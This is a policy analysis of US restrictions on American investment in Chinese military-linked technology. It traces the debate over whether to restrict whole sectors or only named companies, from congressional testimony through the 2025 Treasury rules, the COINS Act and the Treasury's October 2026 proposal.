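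Hill doubted that investment bans worked even where they did cover public securities. He noted that Hikvision's revenue and China Mobile's share price had risen while the companies were on the CMIC list, and that Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC had gone on to produce an advanced 5G chip. Hikvision's revenue is weak evidence, since a ban on American shareholders does not stop customers from buying its cameras. China Mobile's share price is more relevant, because it would probably have suffered if losing American buyers had seriously hurt the company's ability to raise money.

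Harrell replied that the list and the order served different purposes. SenseTime shows how they can complement each other. A sector rule could have covered the investments Americans made in SenseTime while it was still private. The Treasury put the company on the CMIC list in December 2021, the same month the company listed its shares in Hong Kong.

But this arrangement works only if the Treasury keeps the list up to date. Pottinger said that only 68 companies were on it, a tiny part of the network behind China's military modernisation. He also regretted that the Biden administration had dropped subsidiaries from the ban. Under Trump, including them had extended the ban from some 40 named companies to about 1,100. Harrell agreed that the administration should use the list more aggressively, and told Representative Young Kim that it should ban investment in more of these publicly traded securities.

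In May, Harrell went further and told the commission that Americans should normally be barred from investing in companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. He said he could hardly imagine a good reason to refuse a company technology but let Americans finance it. Commissioner Jonathan Stivers replied that the United States was "doing just that".

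Harrell's proposal would remove an obvious inconsistency and cover far more companies than the CMIC list, but it would still leave out publicly traded firms that no agency had named. Alibaba, which trades in New York and Hong Kong and trains some of China's best-known AI models, was not on the CMIC list when the Treasury rules took effect. Harrell argued for a sector rule on the grounds that the government cannot know every dangerous company in advance. That is less of a problem with a company as famous as Alibaba, but officials would still have to decide to name it.

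Harrell also came closer to Hill's view of what such limits achieve. He told the commission that restrictions on exports to Huawei and investment in it had slowed the company for only a couple of years. He now wanted to move towards full blocking sanctions on Huawei, with licences for foreign phone companies that still had its equipment in their networks.

### Limited partners

Pension funds and university endowments often invest as limited partners, who put money into a fund but leave its managers to choose the companies. An American venture fund is a US person and must obey the rules no matter who its partners are, so the exemption for limited partners matters mostly to Americans who invest through funds based abroad.

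The final rule exempts a limited partner that commits no more than $2 million. A larger investor is also exempt if it gets a binding promise that the fund will not use the investor's money for deals that the rules would ban or make reportable. A pension fund could therefore put $100 million into an Asian fund that also backs Chinese chip companies, provided the managers use other partners' money for the chip deals.

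The promise formally keeps the pension fund's dollars out of those deals, but its $100 million may free other partners' money for them and help the managers attract more. A well-known American endowment can also give a fund prestige, and the order listed greater standing among the benefits of American investment. But a limited partner rarely advises the companies in the fund, so this gap undermines Harrell's argument less than it would undermine a program meant to stop all American money.

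### Investments made before the rules

The rules do not require Americans to sell stakes they acquired before 2 January 2025. Investors can also still pay money they owe under binding commitments made before that date. The draft would have exempted only commitments made before the August 2023 order, but the final rule moved the cutoff to January 2025.

Exempting existing investments fits badly with the argument about expertise. An investor who bought 10 percent of a Chinese chip designer in 2021 can keep the shares and a board seat, and go on introducing customers and recommending staff. Buying more shares would normally fall under the rules, but the old stake still gives the investor a reason to help. Pottinger wanted Congress to cover existing investments for this reason. Forced sales would have caused other problems, because American owners might have had to sell cheaply to Chinese buyers,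 who would then have had both the company and whatever it had already learned.

The long delay also gave investors time to finish deals. In his written statement to the commission, Harrell recommended leaving as little time as possible between announcing an export control and enforcing it. He wrote that Huawei had used the warning before the 2020 controls to stockpile chips, and that Chinese chipmakers had hurried to buy equipment before Japanese and Dutch controls began. He did not apply this lesson to investment. The Treasury needed time to consult the public on unfamiliar rules, but almost seventeen months was still a generous warning.

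### American laboratories in China

Some American expertise reaches China without any investment in a Chinese company. Manning said Harrell's written testimony had called for more scrutiny of advanced AI research laboratories that American companies own and run in China. In his spoken answer, Harrell discussed types of AI but did not return to the laboratories.

The rules bar American companies from setting up laboratories in China to do work on the banned list, but let them keep paying for covered work that their Chinese subsidiaries were already doing before January 2025. Microsoft, for example, has had a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. This exemption avoids forcing companies to close laboratories at short notice, but it protects the laboratories where Chinese researchers have had the longest contact with American researchers.

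That contact can matter more than a venture capitalist's advice because it is technical. Tang Xiao'ou, who co-founded SenseTime, had earlier led a research group at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Export controls may restrict some of the technology such a laboratory shares, but neither they nor the investment rules stop a researcher from leaving to start a company. Harrell supported a policy that would draw talent to the United States instead. He told Manning that the country should speed up visas for leading AI researchers, including those in China, with proper security checks.

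## Congress from 2023 to 2026: whether to restrict sectors or named companies

The Treasury wrote its rules under an emergency order that any later president could revoke, so supporters of investment limits also wanted a law. Few members of Congress defended American investment in China's military technology, but members disagreed about whether to restrict whole sectors or only companies the government had named, and Congress did not pass a law until December 2025.

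### Two House bills

The Senate acted first, voting 91 to 6 in July 2023 for a measure that would have required investors to report certain deals but would not have banned any. Senators included it in their version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final act (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

In the House, McCaul and Meeks introduced H.R. 6349, the Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in November 2023. The bill restricted investment by sector, banning some deals and requiring notice of others. It covered the order's three sectors as well as high-performance computing and hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound). It also applied to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

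Barr backed a rival bill from the Financial Services Committee, H.R. 760, which targeted named companies. It would have directed the president to impose full blocking sanctions on Chinese companies tied to military and surveillance work, according to an August summary by the Congressional Research Service (2024).

Jurisdiction played a part in the dispute. Representative Warren Davidson, who sat on both the House Foreign Affairs and Financial Services committees, told Foreign Affairs in January 2024 that sanctions were the right answer and that Financial Services should write them. Representative Bill Huizenga trusted the Treasury's experience with sanctions and had little confidence in the Commerce or State Departments.

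### Why Harrell wanted a law

Harrell supported H.R. 6349 when he testified at the same hearing. He said that "administrations come and go" and that investment limits needed a permanent legal basis, like the one CFIUS eventually received. Congress wrote CFIUS into law only in 2007, more than thirty years after the committee began. Harrell also thought a law would signal that both parties agreed on the policy.

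Pottinger added that courts would give a law more weight than an executive order, and that officials would be less afraid of lawsuits from the companies they restricted. Xiaomi, the phone maker, had brought such a lawsuit, and in March 2021 a federal judge blocked the Trump administration's ban on investment in it, finding too little evidence that it was a military company. The Pentagon soon dropped Xiaomi from its list of such companies.

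Harrell also warned that a bill covering far more sectors might force the Treasury, which was already writing rules, to start again, and might overload the agencies and confuse companies and allies. H.R. 6349 would instead build on that work, and Congress could add to the program later.

This was a good argument in January 2024, when the Treasury had published only an outline of the rules, but it became much weaker once they were finished. Harrell also thought the order's three sectors were not enough. He called the bill's additions valuable, and when Manning asked about the greatest risks from China, he said American capital and business expertise should not help China catch up in certain fields, including parts of green technology.

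Harrell told Representative Young Kim that even a small program would need people at the Treasury to manage it, more technical experts at the Commerce Department, and intelligence agencies that understood what was happening inside China. Asked whether this called for a new agency, Pottinger thought good leadership of the existing ones mattered more.

Opponents could use the same list of needs against the bill. At a Financial Services subcommittee hearing two weeks later, Republicans worried that a new system would cost too much and take too long, according to *Better Investment Barriers* (2024), a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. The Treasury's slow work on the order's narrower program showed that they were right about the time.

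### Front companies and unknown start-ups

Harrell's main evidence for restricting sectors came from export controls. He said that when the Trump administration limited exports to Huawei, China set up front companies to obtain the technology for Huawei. He said this was why the Biden administration restricted advanced chip exports to China as a whole in October 2022, rather than only to individual companies. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, had similarly told McCaul that if Washington sanctioned a company, China could rename it the next day.

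Front companies are probably a smaller problem for a list of banned investments than for a list of banned customers. A chip sold to a front company is as useful to Huawei as one sold to Huawei directly, but an investor wants a share of a real business, and a new shell company has little to offer.

Harrell's stronger argument was about military-civil fusion. If the United States targeted one or two firms, he said, China would mobilise other firms in the sector to do their work. The replacements would be real companies that an American fund might want to own, and none of them would be on the list.

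Representative Brad Schneider asked whether Treasury sanctions would catch an AI start-up that only venture capitalists had noticed. Pottinger said they could easily miss it, because a company's importance sometimes takes years to become apparent. Harrell agreed, saying that Treasury cannot know all of China's millions of companies. The American investments in SenseTime before 2019 were an example of the possible consequences.

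McCaul also complained that the Treasury would not use a list even when it knew about a company. He and Meeks had asked it to decide whether to sanction Hikvision, the surveillance camera maker, and it had declined. Pottinger said the Treasury's sanctions staff worked hard but also had to deal with Iran, Russia and, whenever it tested a missile, North Korea.

To address this, Barr's bill would make the Treasury explain to Congress every year why it had not fully sanctioned companies such as Hikvision, and keep the government's various lists up to date. That might have helped with companies officials were reluctant to name, but not with companies they didn't know about.

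A sector rule avoids the staffing problem largely by shifting the work to investors. Pottinger thought this was simpler for everyone, and said some investment funds had told him they wanted clear limits so that less scrupulous competitors could not profit from deals the funds had turned down. He also said that China was shutting down or taking control of the research firms that foreigners use to check Chinese companies. He meant this as an argument against lists, but the loss of these firms is nearly as much of a problem for sector rules, because an American fund now has to find out for itself what a Chinese start-up is working on.

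### What full sanctions can do

Barr disputed that restricting sectors was the tougher policy. He asked Pottinger whether sector restrictions would stop Beijing from subsidising a company or stop the company from selling its products worldwide, and Pottinger conceded that they would not necessarily do either.

Full blocking sanctions reach further, since the target can hardly make or receive payments in dollars. Foreign banks and companies often avoid the target because they might lose access to the American financial system or be sanctioned themselves. The target can therefore lose customers, suppliers and foreign investors. Hill thought these sanctions might also persuade other G7 countries to join, since the United States could press them to enforce the same list.

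Barr was right that sanctions do more damage to a company the government has already identified. But they don't help the government find companies, and H.R. 6349 was meant to cover young companies that officials might not know about.

A list is also clearer than a sector-wide restriction. Hill said that with ByteDance, naming the company was better than trying to cut off investment in AI. Davidson argued that big companies could lobby for favourable rules while small ones were left with the paperwork, and asked whether the witnesses represented big technology companies. Harrell, who also advised companies and investors as an attorney, said he was representing himself and had no financial interest in the outcome. Davidson's concern was reasonable, since a large fund can pay lawyers to interpret a definition of AI much more easily than a small manufacturer can.

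### Harrell's answer: use both, with care

Kim asked whether Congress could reconcile the two approaches. Harrell said sanctions were appropriate for companies involved in human rights abuses or other "truly nefarious" activities, but urged caution about sanctioning very large companies. All of China's major mobile operators were on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military. If the United States fully sanctioned them, he said, American companies could no longer do business in China, because their employees there could not use the telephone.

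The example shows why the government should not automatically sanction every company on the Pentagon's list. It could still sanction a mobile operator, because the Treasury can license particular dealings, such as paying a phone bill. Harrell proposed similar licences for Huawei's foreign customers four months later. But someone has to foresee each exception, and a mistake could disrupt thousands of ordinary businesses.

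Pottinger agreed that full sanctions could sometimes be "overkill". He thought a combined law should not force officials to use both tools in every case. Barr said the approaches were not necessarily incompatible, and McCaul was already negotiating with him. The House Select Committee on China had also recommended combining them, as Emily Kilcrease noted in January 2024 testimony published by the think tank CNAS.

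### Pottinger's larger program

Pottinger and Harrell both supported sector rules but disagreed about how far to go. Pottinger wanted Congress to consider adding biotechnology, directed energy, space, advanced manufacturing, robotics and some green energy. He also wanted the rules to cover shares in listed companies and investments that Americans already held, and to ban deals where the Biden administration planned only to require notice.

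Harrell called the desire for a broader law legitimate but wanted to start small, because he expected a "learning curve" for agencies and companies.

Harmful deals can go ahead while officials wait and learn. But Pottinger argued for sector rules because they were simple, and they would be less simple in the fields he wanted to add. Biotechnology, for example, includes both insulin and biological weapons. Under an outright ban, investors would also stop reporting the deals that could show officials which parts of a sector are dangerous.

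### The COINS Act of December 2025

Congress came close to passing investment restrictions in December 2024, when negotiators put them into a stopgap spending bill. House leaders dropped them, along with many other provisions, after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill.

Trump issued the America First Investment Policy on 21 February 2025. In the memorandum, his administration began a review of Biden's order and said it would consider extending the order to biotechnology, hypersonics, aerospace, advanced manufacturing and directed energy. It would also consider restricting investments in publicly traded securities and investments by pension funds and university endowments. These proposals were much closer to Pottinger's program than to Harrell's, but the memorandum did not itself change the Treasury rules.

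On 18 December 2025 Trump signed the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which contained the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) described strong support from both parties. The law authorises bans and reporting requirements in the same five sectors that McCaul had listed at the 2024 hearing: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonics. It covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro.

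There is no readily available comment by Harrell on the COINS Act, but his earlier testimony can be set against it:

| Harrell's position in 2023 and 2024 | The COINS Act |
|---|---|
| Give the program a permanent legal basis | Puts it in the Defense Production Act |
| Start with a few critical sectors and add more if needed | Names five sectors and lets the Treasury add others |
| Build on the Treasury's existing work | Keeps the basic framework but requires new rules |
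| Use full blocking sanctions with care | Allows the president to sanction companies in the defence and surveillance sectors, but does not require it |
| Ban investment in more listed companies with military links | Makes the Treasury report on whether companies on other government lists belong on the CMIC list |

The law gave Harrell most of what he had asked for and Barr part of what he wanted. Its sanctions power and reports to Congress resemble those in Barr's bill, but it does not require sanctions, as his bill did.

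Harrell got the least of what he wanted on listed companies, where the law provides for a report rather than a ban. Representative John Moolenaar, who chaired the House Select Committee on China, said the law would help stop "the hard-earned money of American retirees and investors" from building up China's military, according to the research firm Kharon. But most retirees who invest in China do so through listed shares and funds, which the new program largely does not restrict.

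The law firm Covington (2025) called the act a modest expansion of the existing rules. That described the text fairly, but the act left most of the important definitions to the Treasury. Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* said more cautiously that the Treasury could widen some parts of the program and narrow others.

### The Treasury's proposal of October 2026

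The act gave the Treasury 450 days to write new rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rules the department proposed on 22 October 2026 are a large expansion.

The proposal includes the first official figures on how the existing program has worked. Investors reported roughly 100 semiconductor and AI deals in about 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That is about five a month, which fits Harrell's expectation that a narrow program would affect few deals. The figures don't cover banned deals that investors gave up or made without telling anyone. The Treasury said it had also been watching investments that investors might have failed to report or that the rules might have banned.

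The biggest change is that the proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, regardless of its purpose or how much computing power its developer used. The Treasury calls these "super intelligence" systems, but Wiseman and Tang explained in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) that this is simply Trump's favoured term for AI. The definition covers agent software, robots, self-driving cars and drones, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026).

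This would restrict much of the investment Harrell wanted to leave alone. The Chinese hotel in his example could still buy its chatbot, but an American could not invest in the start-up that made it.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Rhodium attributed it to the speed of progress in AI, which has made it hard to identify advanced models with any single benchmark. A flat ban also spares investors from estimating training compute. Regularly updating the thresholds would have kept more of the harmless companies out of the ban, but investors would have had to keep up with the changes.

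The Treasury also used its power to add sectors, proposing to include biotechnology. The ban would cover companies that use biological systems to make medicines, vaccines or biofuels, and those that make brain-computer interfaces, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Rhodium had expected the Treasury to begin by requiring notice of investments, so that it could learn where the risks were. Harrell would also have started this way. The ban could be costly, because biotechnology attracted much of the American venture capital that went to China in the years before Biden's order.

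The proposal uses lists as well as sectors. A deal that investors would normally only have to report would be illegal if the Chinese company were on the Pentagon's list of military companies or the Commerce Department's Entity List. This combines the two approaches sensibly, because it uses what officials already know about a company without cutting off its other business. An American office in Shanghai, for example, could still get phone service from a company on either list. But the ban would apply only to companies doing work that the rules cover, and Americans could still buy publicly traded shares. Harrell had wanted a broader ban on investing in Entity List companies.

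Sector rules were also open to evasion. The American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore, and Rhodium reported that the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the deal. Under the proposal, a company would count as Chinese, wherever it was registered, if a Chinese person or government body could direct its management or if its main business activities were in China.

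The rules would also cover more activity by foreign companies. An American executive who knowingly directed a European firm to make a deal would have to report it personally if an American investor would have had to report the same deal. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar controls, partly because American drug companies could otherwise lose Chinese opportunities to European rivals. Harrell had hoped that allies' own rules would make it unnecessary for American rules to cover foreign companies in this way.

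The public has until 7 December 2026 to comment, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Until the new rules take effect, the narrower rules from January 2025 still apply.
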